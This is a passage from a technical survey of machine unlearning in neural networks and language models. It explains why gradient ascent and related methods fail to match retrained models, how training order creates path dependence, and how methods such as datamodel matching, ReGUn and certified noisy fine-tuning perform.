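The formula also complicates the claim that dependence between the two sets is what makes ascent fail. Random forget sets depend strongly on the retain set, yet in the KLoM tests, ascent did less damage with random images than with influential ones. One likely reason is that a retrained model already predicts most random images well, so e is small. When Zhao and colleagues compared deleting random MNIST digits with deleting a whole class, the retrained model's total error on the forget set was 4.6 times as large for the class. The measures of overlap grew by only 30% to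 60%. (The class sets were about twice as large, which explains part of the increase in error.)

For neural networks, the formula is only an approximation near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tested it by starting from the retrained model. They report that a run starting from the original model can reach a different solution, where the prediction fails. On a language model with about a billion weights, their overlap scores partly predicted which retained examples descent-ascent and two related methods would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. Simpler scores based on each example's loss or gradient did about as well.

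Training can reduce the overlap between forget-set and retain-set gradients. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) examines networks that were trained long after they had fitted their data, until they suddenly began to generalise. The paper attributes their better unlearning to these gradients being closer to perpendicular. But it reports a correlation of about 0.45 between them, which corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees, so even these networks are far from meeting Melamed and colleagues' assumption.

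### Damage to similar examples

If overlap carries the damage, it should fall mainly on examples that resemble the forgotten ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for linear regression. After gradient ascent on one deleted input x_F, the expected squared error on a retained input x_q exceeds the retrained model's by an amount proportional to

(x_q · x_F)²

apart from a term that shrinks as the data set grows. Doubling the overlap therefore quadruples the damage.

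Random relabelling has a similar effect. Dolgova and Stich analysed it in logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples. Training on random labels changes the model's outputs on the forget set, and also on each retained example whose input has a component in the span of the forgotten inputs. With weight decay and enough steps, training only on random labels pushes the predicted probability towards one half for every input, which is not what a retrained model would predict.

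Adding training on the retained data only partly solves this. In the limit of a very small penalty, training on the whole retain set restores the retrained model's average outputs on the retained examples. Predictions for new inputs that overlap with the forget set can still be wrong, because the retained data don't fully determine those predictions.

In an experiment on CIFAR-100, Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the training images of couches and kept the other half in the retain set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

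| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random relabelling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Retrained model | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |

After gradient ascent, the network got a third of the retained couches wrong, although the last column suggests almost no harm. It did slightly worse on them than on the deleted couches, so ascent had weakened its recognition of couches in general instead of removing particular pictures. Random relabelling left 88.2% accuracy on the retained couches, 11.5 points below the retrained model. It also reduced accuracy on the retain set as a whole, so some of that loss isn't specific to couches. However, when Dolgova and Stich grouped images by similarity to the forget set, the most similar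 images showed the largest gap from the retrained model.

They blame the random labels, because a retrained network wouldn't give random answers for the deleted couches. To test this, they replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on the retained images most similar to the forget set. Accuracy on the retained couches rose to 97.4%, and accuracy on the deleted ones came within six points of the retrained model's 47.4%. When they trained the small network on random retained images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, but accuracy on the retained couches was still 97.6%, so the choice of targets mattered most for the forget set.

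### When retraining learns something new

Retraining can also produce a model that relies on patterns the original never learned. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, construct such a case with a small non-convex network. Every input contains a shortcut, which is a number that always agrees with the label, and two other numbers whose product agrees with the label in the retain set and disagrees with it in the forget set. Dolgova et al. scale these two numbers so that the effects of the two sets cancel out, however small the forget set is.

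The original network therefore learns only the shortcut. In the retrained network, the shortcut is negligible compared with the product. To match the retrained network, an unlearning method has to build up the product feature, which the original network lacks.

Random relabelling doesn't achieve this. If a fraction p of the data is to be forgotten, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product's settles at (1 − p)/(2p), or 49.5 when p is 1%, whereas in the retrained network it goes to zero. Adding training on the retain set doesn't change the result.

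Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance. The product has the wrong sign in the forget set, so raising the loss there strengthens the correct pattern. But if the initial weights are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough, ascent needs almost as much training time as retraining. (Each ascent step processes only the forget set, so it could still use less computation.)

Dolgova and colleagues also compared the features of larger networks. They removed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images and applied several unlearning methods to a small vision transformer. They then replaced the final layer and trained only the new one to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained network and 89.7% with the original one, but 84.4% after NegGrad+ and 75.5% after random relabelling. On this test, leaving the network unchanged came closer to retraining than either method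 did.

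## Why does the order of training change what unlearning does?

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text first, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights, so the same unlearning steps can affect them differently. Researchers call this path dependence. Gradient ascent can't correct for it because its update rule uses only the current weights and the forget set, not the order of training.

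In the two-weight model, the retained point has inputs (1, 0) and label 1, and the forgotten point has inputs (1, 1) and label 3. Suppose training starts from (0, 0) and fits one point completely before moving on to the other. If the retained point comes first, the weights go to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). In the opposite order, they go to (1.5, 1.5) and then to (1, 1.5). Deleting the forgotten point leaves only one point to train on, so retraining gives the same model for both orders.

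| Model | Weights | Prediction for the retained point | Prediction for the forgotten point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten point learned last | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Forgotten point learned first | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Retrained model | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

With a step size of 0.01, 35 steps of ascent lower the second model's prediction for the forgotten point from 2.5 to about 1. The first model's error on that point is zero, so ascent never changes its prediction, and no number of steps suits both models.

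### Why two steps don't commute

Order already matters for a single pair of steps. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two losses at the current weights, and H_A and H_B their Hessians. A step on loss A moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes the gradient of loss B by about −ηH_B g_A before the second step begins. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) gives the resulting difference between the two orders, to leading order, as

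θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

In the two-weight model, taking one step on each point from (0, 0) gives weights that differ by only (0.0008, −0.0004) between the two orders. When both stages run to completion, the weights differ by (1, −0.5).

According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), order doesn't affect the final solution when the loss is convex, but in a neural network it can determine which valley training ends in. The claim about convex losses holds only if all the data stay in the loss. Training on both points together would have led to (1, 2) in any order. Staged training depends on order, even though each stage has a convex loss, because each stage leaves out the data from the one before.

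### Why an operator can't just subtract an example's steps

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, used the same kind of expansion to study how far an operator can reverse training. They approximated the weights after t steps as

w_t ≈ w₀ − η · (sum of all the batch gradients at w₀) + (terms that depend on order)

The order of the batches doesn't affect the sum, so the operator can remove an example from it by adding back that example's gradient at the starting weights. If training made m passes with batches of size b, this means adding

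(ηm/b) ∇L(w₀; x*)

where x* is the deleted example. The whole operation costs about as much as one gradient computation. (One formula in the paper takes the gradient at the final weights instead, which would make the operation a step of ordinary gradient ascent.)

The other terms are much harder to remove. They multiply the Hessian at each step by the gradients from all the earlier steps, so the deleted example affects every step after it. Thudi and colleagues counted at least t − 1 of the largest terms that contain the example, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With a batch size of one, removing them would take as much computation as training did.

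In the two-weight model, the error left after unlearning depends on the order of training. Starting from (0, 0), training takes one step on each point. If the forgotten point comes second, adding back its gradient brings the weights within 0.0006 of the retrained ones. If it comes first, the error is 0.0012, because the step on the retained point starts from weights that the forgotten point has already changed.

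Thudi and colleagues turned their analysis into an estimate of the error that remains after adding back the gradient:

e = η² · σ · ‖w_t − w₀‖ · (t − 1)/2

Here σ is the Hessian's largest singular value, a measure of curvature, averaged over the training steps. In two experiments on ResNet-18 that varied only the length of training, e correlated with the actual distance between the unlearned and retrained weights at 0.93 and 0.97. A high correlation is to be expected there, because both quantities grow with the number of steps. But across 160 training set-ups, the correlations were still 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100.

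The formula suggests training so that the weights move less, and Thudi and colleagues did this by penalising the spread of the network's outputs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a strong penalty lowered e from 132 to 86 but also lowered test accuracy from 77.1% to 68.5%. For DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on film reviews, the estimated error fell from 85 to 9 while accuracy stayed at 92%.

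Moving a model's weights closer to the retrained weights doesn't necessarily improve privacy. Thudi and colleagues also tested amnesiac unlearning, which logs every update involving an example and later adds those updates back. The distance to the retrained weights correlated only weakly with the score of a membership attack (−0.29 and −0.02).

### How ascent amplifies a difference

Reversing training is hard even for an operator who knows the training order. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning methods that ignore this order and proves that gradient ascent can make two models with different training histories diverge exponentially.

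Their theorem is about linear regression with more weights than examples. The first stage finds the weights θ_A that minimise the squared error on data set A plus a ridge penalty. The second stage then minimises

‖X_B θ − y_B‖² + μ_B ‖θ − θ_A‖²

The penalty keeps the weights near those from the first stage. Running the stages in this order gives weights θ_AB, and running them in the opposite order gives θ_BA. Each stage has exactly one minimum, but the second stage's minimum depends on where the first stage ended.

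The operator then runs ascent on k forgotten examples with inputs X_U and labels y_U:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ (X_U θ_{t−1} − y_U)

Let Δ_t be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels and leaves

Δ_t = (I + M) Δ_{t−1}, where M = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U

and therefore Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀.

The initial difference has two parts. One is at right angles to all the forgotten inputs, and M maps it to zero, so ascent leaves it unchanged. The other lies in the span of the forgotten inputs. Along each of M's k eigenvectors in the span, ascent multiplies the difference by 1 + λ per step, where λ is the matching eigenvalue. Every such λ is positive if the forgotten inputs are linearly independent, so this part grows. In the two-weight model, the difference (1, −0.5) splits into (0.25, 0.25) in the span and (0.75, −0.75)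 at right angles to it, and the part in the span grows by 4% per step.

Let P_U Δ₀ be the part inside the span, and let ρ be the average of the eigenvalues λ, weighted by how much of that part lies along each eigenvector. Let σ_U measure how strongly changes inside the span affect predictions on m test inputs. Once the growing part is large enough compared with the fixed part, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

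σ_U² ‖P_U Δ₀‖² (1 + ρ)^(2t) / (4m)

With ρ = 0.1, this lower bound grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 14,000, in 50 steps. Yu and colleagues also prove that the part inside the span is nonzero with probability one when the data are drawn from continuous distributions.

If both models' predictions were within an average squared distance of ε from those of a single retrained model, they would be within 4ε of each other by the same measure. So if the lower bound on the distance between them exceeds 4ε, at least one model's predictions must be more than ε from the retrained model's.

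The theorem compares the models after the same number of steps, so it rules out a fixed recipe that works for every history. It doesn't rule out choosing a suitable number of steps for each model when the operator knows its history. Gradient ascent makes the difference between the models grow exponentially, while the order of training only creates the initial difference. Models whose training stopped at different points diverge in the same way, as the runs from (1, 1.9) and (1, 2.1) did earlier.

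Training on the same data in a different order produces different models. Radić and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers the reverse case, in which different data sets produce the same model.

### Four orders of the same four stages

Yu and colleagues then looked for path dependence in language models. They took five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one on four data sets:

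- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors
- 8,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with worked solutions
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, each beginning with an apology

The refusals were the forget set. Their training stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept the same order. The researchers then applied one pass of unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO (the bounded loss described earlier) or SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original.

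The table shows the results for gradient ascent. Each score is the fall in the average log probability of the standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
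| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

For Llama 1B, a score of 7.89 means the refusals became roughly 2,700 times less probable, while 0.18 means they became about 1.2 times less probable. Every model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In Qwen 14B, ascent even made the refusals more probable on average. The score includes the rephrasings, so some of the probability may have moved from the wording in the forget set to similar wordings.

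The pattern has exceptions. Yu and colleagues mention one among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their results contain two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. Qwen 1.5B forgot least when the refusals came first, and Qwen 14B forgot less when they came first or second than when they came last. Forgetting also does not always increase with the time since learning. With gradient ascent, Qwen 14B forgot most when the refusals came third and hardly at all when they came first.

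Gradient ascent starts slowly on well-learned examples, which is a likely cause of the recency effect. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that the falling learning rate at the end of training leaves the model closely fitted to the data from its last stage. But the starting probabilities don't explain everything, because for both Llama 1B and Llama 8B, two versions with nearly identical initial predictions behaved differently during unlearning.

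The side effects also varied with the order. With gradient ascent, Qwen 14B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 6 points when the refusals came first but fell by 22.5 when they came third. Llama 13B gained between 12 and 36 points, depending on the order. Slow forgetting often came with less damage to other abilities, but when Qwen 1.5B had learned the refusals last, ascent barely reduced them and its maths accuracy still fell by 55 points.

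These figures measure changes, while the theorem is about the final models. Models that start with different accuracies need different changes to reach the same target, so a spread of more than 20 points in the changes doesn't by itself prove that the final models differ that much. The forgetting scores are harder to explain this way. A model that has just learned the refusals probably gives them a high probability, so it should need a large reduction, but its reduction was usually the smallest.

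Chance accounts for some of the variation. Yu and colleagues used multiple random seeds, four in total, only for Qwen 1.5B. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps but widened as unlearning continued. Path dependence also appeared at other learning rates and with another learning-rate schedule, although the recency effect in Llama appeared only at the higher rates.

### Forgetting one wording or a whole answer

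In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues took 40 unsafe prompts they had written and wrote three responses to each: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the three kinds of response in all six orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the offers.

In four of the six training orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the alternative offer also became less likely, and both became less likely than the refusal.

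Yu and colleagues call the first outcome superficial forgetting and the second deep forgetting. Deep forgetting is clearly better for safety, because a model that forgets superficially still offers to help in other words. But if the goal is to match a retrained model, superficial forgetting may be better. A model retrained without one wording would still have learned the alternative, so it should still give that alternative a fairly high probability.

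### Is there still one retrained model to match?

Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, retraining is an ill-posed target for unlearning methods that use only the forget set. One objection is that each training order could have its own retrained model, in which case two models with different histories shouldn't end up alike.

The objection applies to some versions of the theorem's set-up. If the forget set is only part of data set A, retraining on the rest of A and then B generally gives different weights from retraining in the opposite order. The objection doesn't apply to the main language-model experiment, where removing the refusals leaves the same training order wherever they were placed: instructions, then invented authors, then maths. All four versions of a model therefore have the same retrained target, apart from random variation between runs. Yu and colleagues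 didn't train that target model, so their results show that the four versions moved apart but not how far each was from the target.

Other work defines the target by keeping the order fixed. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study training stages that use the same kind of penalty as Yu and colleagues' theorem. Their target is the model produced by running the same procedure on the remaining stages in sequence. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, likewise removes the deleted examples from the training history and keeps the rest in its original order.

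With this definition, the retrained model is as well defined after staged training as after ordinary training. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning already covers staged training, because the training procedure A can include the order of the stages. The difficulty is practical. A developer normally knows the order, but someone who downloads a finished model may not, and gradient ascent doesn't use it in either case.

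Keeping the order fixed also shows that the recency effect is about the speed of ascent rather than how hard the data are to remove. In Hu and colleagues' analysis, a later stage multiplies the remaining difference between the original and retrained models by at most

λ / (μ + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and μ is the loss's minimum curvature. If the two are equal, each later stage at least halves the difference. (For non-convex losses, μ can be negative, and the factor is then above 1, so the difference may grow.) Recent data can therefore have the most influence left to remove, which is where ascent tends to be slowest.

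Recent training is also the easiest to redo. Stewart tested this on convex problems with an optimiser that stores information from its latest steps. When the deleted data came from recent training, rerunning a short window of updates without it reached the target exactly. When the deleted data was scattered through the training history, the short window left an error of 205, compared with 188 for doing nothing. A window five times as long reduced the error to 0.007.

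### Does adding retained data solve the problem?

Yu and colleagues argue that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can't match retraining if it ignores the training history and uses only gradients from the forget set. Their argument doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or have certified guarantees.

However, adding descent on retained data doesn't necessarily stop two models from diverging. For linear regression, subtracting one model's descent-ascent update from the other's again cancels the labels. The difference between their weights grows in directions where the forget-set loss has more curvature than the retained loss, and shrinks where it has less. An overparameterised model usually has directions that change predictions on the forgotten examples but not on the retained ones, so the difference still grows in those directions.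 In the two-weight model, adding an equal descent step on the retained point only slows the fastest growth from 4% to 3.2% a step.

Oracle matching avoids this by supplying the missing targets. In the two-weight model, it reaches the retrained weights from both (2, 1) and (1, 1.5).

### The order of examples during ascent

The formula for two descent steps also holds for two ascent steps, so the order in which ascent processes the forget set also matters. The operator can choose this order, unlike the order of past training.

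*On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* (2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, tested the effect on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With the same images and number of steps, changing the order of the forget set changed the balance between forgetting and performance on the retain set. Sorting the images by uncertainty, loss or gradient length consistently pushed the results towards one extreme or the other, while random orders gave widely varying results.

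Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, recommend starting with the examples the model is most certain about. Image and text classifiers unlearned in this order forgot effectively and kept more of their performance on the retain set than those unlearned in a random order. They attribute the improvement to smaller early weight changes.

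A model with one weight shows how order can change the result. Suppose the weight is 1, and the correct class's score is 2 times the weight for an image the model is unsure about and 6 times the weight for an image it is confident about. With a learning rate of 0.5, ascent on the confident image and then the uncertain one lowers the weight to 0.872. The opposite order lowers it to 0.866, because the first step makes the model less sure of the confident image, so that image's step is about twice as large as when it goes first. The gap is small after two steps, but it can grow over many steps.

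*CUFG* (2025) had already arranged forget-set examples from easy to hard, using the trained model's confidence in them. *CUNO* (2026), which tests unlearning in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, combines a gradual order with NPO. When *CUNO* kept the order but replaced NPO with gradient ascent, the order alone did not prevent the model from collapsing.

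## What makes iterative unlearning more reliable, and what does it cost?

Each explanation for the failures suggests a remedy. If gradient ascent goes wrong because the operator doesn't know the targets, estimates of the targets should help. If fine-tuning fails because the weights never move in some directions, random noise can move them in those directions. If the result depends on the order of training, the operator can return to an earlier point in that training. Researchers have tried all of these, and most work to some degree, but several need so much preparation that retraining would take less computation for a single deletion request.

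### Predicting a retrained model's outputs

Oracle matching works well on small image networks, but it needs a retrained model's outputs. Georgiev and colleagues replace these outputs with predictions from data attribution, which estimates how a model's outputs would change if its training set changed. They call the method datamodel matching:

1. Before any deletion request arrives, the operator trains many networks, each on a different random subset of the training data, and records their outputs on an image x.
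2. The operator fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the list of examples in each subset. This regression is the datamodel. It gives each training example i a coefficient βᵢ(x), which estimates how much that example adds to the output on x.
3. When a request arrives, the operator starts from the original model's output and subtracts the effects of the forget set:

   h(x) = f(x; θ₀) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in F

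4. The operator fine-tunes the original model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and h(x), on the forget set and a random sample of the retain set.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 6 on a cat photograph. The photograph's own coefficient is 2, and the forget set contains 40 similar photographs with coefficients of 0.05 each. The target score is then 6 − 2 − (40 × 0.05) = 2.

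The prediction is approximate because the effects of training points don't add up exactly. In the two-weight model, training on the forgotten point raises the model's prediction for that point from 1 to 3 if the retained point is also in the training set, but from 0 to 3 if it isn't. A plain regression on all four possible training sets averages these effects to 2.5, so the target comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. Single examples matter much less in a large training set. For the CIFAR-10 images that Georgiev and colleagues inspected, the predicted outputs closely matched those of retrained networks.

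Datamodel matching came close to full retraining on KLoM for the forget, retain and validation sets, on both CIFAR-10 and Living-17. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computation of full retraining, did much better than partial retraining with the same amount of computation, and didn't reduce accuracy. Approximate targets were enough to fix most of the problem, which is good evidence that missing targets cause much of it.

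An operator could also stop after the third step and serve the predicted outputs directly. But every new input would then need its own datamodel, and the original weights would still exist, which may not satisfy a deletion request.

The targets have to include the effects of examples on one another. When Georgiev and colleagues subtracted only each image's effect on itself, the predictions were just as good for random forget sets, whose images are mostly unrelated, but clearly worse for non-random sets, especially on the worst-scoring images. In the cat example, this shortcut would give a target of 4 instead of 2. Multiplying all the self-effects by a constant didn't make up for the missing effects between images.

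Most of the computation goes into estimating the coefficients, for which Georgiev and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 40,000 trained networks. With more networks, the datamodels kept getting better at predicting the effect of random changes to the training set, but the unlearning scores began to level off. The operator does this estimation once, so the researchers leave it out of their comparison with retraining. If each extra network took as much computation as a full training run, the operator would need at least 1,000 separate requests before datamodel matching took less computation than retraining every time. The experiments covered only one request per model, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that the operator may need to estimate the coefficients again after many updates.

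TRAK, a faster attribution method, estimates the effects from an approximate formula and needs about a thousandth of the computation. Its KLoM scores were worse than the full version's but much better than those of ascent, fine-tuning and SCRUB. Even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much computation as training the original model, so they save no computation for a single unlearning request.

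Like oracle matching, datamodel matching still gives results that differ from a retrained network's on the worst-scoring retained images. It has no formal guarantee, and it is hard to scale up because each class score needs its own predictions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so applying the method directly would take a great deal of computation.

### One target for a whole batch

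Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, avoid data attribution by taking the target from images that the model never trained on. For each batch of forget-set images, their method, ReGUn, draws held-out images with the same mix of classes. It runs the original model on them and averages the predicted probabilities into one distribution, q. Fine-tuning then minimises

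λ_F · (average KL divergence from q to the predictions on the forget-set batch) + λ_R · (loss on a retained batch)

where λ_F and λ_R are constants.

Every image in the batch has the same target, although a retrained model's output would vary from image to image. If a CIFAR-10 batch has equal numbers of all ten classes, q gives each class a probability of about 10%. A retrained network would still give most cat photographs a high probability of being cats. A network that fully matched this target would have forgotten far too much, so the result depends on how strongly training on the retained data counteracts the target and on when training stops.

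The method still did well in practice. The table shows results for Swin-T, an image network with 28 million weights, after unlearning a random 10% of the Tiny-ImageNet images available for training. The attack score is the chance that a membership attack rates a forgotten image as more likely than an unseen one to be training data, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack score (%) |
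|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100.0 | 61.0 | 86.4 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 61.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 53.0 | 46.5 | 57.2 |
| SalUn | 64.4 | 49.9 | 55.8 |
| ReGUn | 63.3 | 52.7 | 49.9 |
| Retrained model | 59.5 | 59.3 | 50.3 |

ReGUn's attack score almost matched the retrained network's, but its test accuracy was 6.6 points lower. When the forget set was 1% of the data, ReGUn forgot too much. Its accuracy on the forgotten images fell to 52.9%, compared with 61.5% for the retrained network, and SalUn came closer to the retrained network overall.

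Mirlach and colleagues also tried computing q with a retrained network instead of the original, and it made little difference. Averaging over the batch removed about 90% or more of the disagreement between the two networks. It presumably also removes most of what a retrained network could reveal about individual images.

Deleting a whole class is harder. If every image in the batch shows a dog, the original model recognises most of the held-out dogs, so training towards q makes the network keep recognising dogs, whereas a retrained network would recognise none. Mirlach and colleagues found that a retrained network gives a better target in this case.

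ReGUn takes little more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because each step adds only one extra pass of held-out images through the original model. The operator can set those images aside before training or obtain them later, as long as the model never trained on them. In the main experiments they made up about 9% of the original training data, although performance on CIFAR-10 hardly changed when only a tiny fraction of them was used. ReGUn has no formal guarantee.

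### Forget-set gradients that don't run away

For strongly convex losses, an operator can use the forget set without knowing the targets and still get a guarantee. Van Waerebeke and colleagues replace the usual gradient on a retained example r with

∇ℓ(θ; r) − ∇ℓ(θ₀; r) − (|F|/|R|) ∇ℓ(θ₀; f)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and f is an example from the forget set. A descent step subtracts this expression, so its last term pushes uphill on the forget set.

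Ordinary descent-ascent recomputes the forget-set gradient as the weights change, and that gradient can keep growing. This method always computes it at the original weights. The original model minimizes the loss on all the data, so the last two terms cancel on average. The average step is therefore zero at the retrained minimum, and the method stops there instead of overshooting.

The extra terms make the updates smaller and reduce the random variation between steps, because near θ₀ the two gradients on the same retained example almost cancel. Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that when the required error is low, their method needs fewer steps than any certified gradient method that doesn't use the forget set.

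The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and the method loses its advantage when a network fits its training data perfectly. In that case, every example's gradient at θ₀ is zero, so the extra terms vanish and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data.

### Noise that hides the starting point

Fine-tuning does not change a weight whose gradient on the retained data is zero, but adding random noise changes every weight. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses this noise to give an (ε, δ) guarantee without assuming that the loss is convex or even smooth.

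Their main method first shrinks the original weight vector to a length of at most C₀ if it is longer. Each step is then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η [clip(gₜ) + λθₜ] + ξₜ₊₁

where gₜ is the gradient on a retained batch, clip shortens it to a length of at most C₁, λ is the strength of weight decay, and ξ adds an independent random number to each weight. After enough noisy steps to meet the guarantee, the operator continues with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. This last stage can't weaken the guarantee because it doesn't use the forget set.

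Noise helps by hiding the difference between a run of the procedure that starts from the original model and one that starts from a retrained model. Clipping limits how far the gradients can push the two runs apart in a single step, and weight decay pulls them together, so there is less difference for the noise to hide. In the two-weight model, the second weight starts at 2 in the original model and at 0 in the retrained one, and ordinary fine-tuning changes neither value. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 and there is no weight decay, then after 100 steps the possible values of this weight form two bell curves centred at 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 10. They overlap so much that the formula from Descent-to-Delete gives ε just under 1 for δ = 0.00001.

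The unlearned model is compared with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps and fine-tuning. Mu and Klabjan call this a weaker form of certified unlearning because it doesn't show that the result resembles an ordinary retrained model. It still protects the person who asked for the deletion, since the retrained model never used that person's data.

Koloskova and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, using a random 10% forget set, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes over the data each approach needed to reach a given accuracy.

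| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The saving was 44% at 40% accuracy but only 23% at 50%, and both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. In one run, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but it overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

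For a larger model, the researchers kept a ResNet-18 trained on public images and applied unlearning only to a small three-layer network on top of it. Noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Training with differential privacy from the start, which would remove the need for a separate unlearning step, never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a much looser ε of 50.

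### Adding noise to one part at a time

Noise does more damage in larger networks because the length of the noise vector grows with the number of weights, while clipping limits the gradient's length. If a network has d weights and the noise on each has standard deviation σ, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. This is about 141σ for 20,000 weights and 3,300σ for the 11 million in ResNet-18.

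Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied Koloskova and colleagues' method to ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that, with this kind of analysis, the noise can't go below a certain minimum no matter how many steps the operator takes.

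Their remedy divides the weight space into k orthogonal blocks. The operator freezes all but one block, applies the noisy steps to it, then moves to the next, so every direction eventually receives noise. With four blocks, the noise vector at each step is half as long as it would be without the division. Dolgova and Stich prove that the overall guarantee stays the same if the operator divides the privacy budget among the blocks.

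They make a second change because the original guarantee is too strong to be useful. It holds for any two starting points, including a trained network and a random one. If the procedure fails to reach some accuracy 10% of the time from the trained network, then with ε = 1 it can fail at most about 27% of the time from a random one. A random network would therefore usually reach that accuracy in the same number of steps, so the procedure would amount to fast retraining. This complicates Koloskova and colleagues' explanation that their networks recover quickly because they keep useful information from the original training. Some of the measured saving may exist only because the retraining procedure was slower than necessary.

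Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. They obtain it from ten pairs of training runs that share random choices but differ in the deleted data. The guarantee then holds only if the estimate is high enough. If the operator uses the largest of the ten distances, they can be 95% confident only that a new pair would exceed it less than 26% of the time, which is far above a δ of 0.00001. The operator also has to repeat the calibration if the type of deletion changes substantially.

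When both methods used the same distance estimate, adding noise in blocks reduced accuracy less and led to a better recovery on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results were similar with two, four or ten blocks. When Dolgova and Stich deleted one CIFAR-10 class, the unlearned network misclassified every deleted image, as the retrained one did. The unlearned network's test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% after retraining, and unlearning took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. If each calibration run took as long as retraining, the 20 runs would add about 15 hours.

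### Changing only some of the weights

In linear regression, fine-tuning can match retraining if the operator first removes the part of the weights used only for the forget set. Ding and colleagues prove this for forget and retain sets with separate features. In the two-weight model, setting the second weight to zero changes the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0), the same weights as the retrained model.

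When the data to be forgotten and the retained data share features, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping those features. If the operator removes them, fine-tuning has to relearn them and may not succeed when it uses only some of the retained data.

Deep networks don't divide so neatly, so the practical method computes the gradient of the retain-set loss for each weight and freezes the weights with the largest gradients. It then trains the other weights using random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. SalUn instead trains the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Both methods rely on small differences between gradients, because most weights in a well-trained network have gradients near zero.

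The table gives results for ResNet-18 with random forget sets. The last column shows how many forgotten images a membership attack labelled "unseen".

| Data set and method | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Labelled unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 97.6 | 94.1 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, retention-based mask | 96.8 | 93.9 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 94.2 | 94.3 | 13.9 |
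| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 72.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
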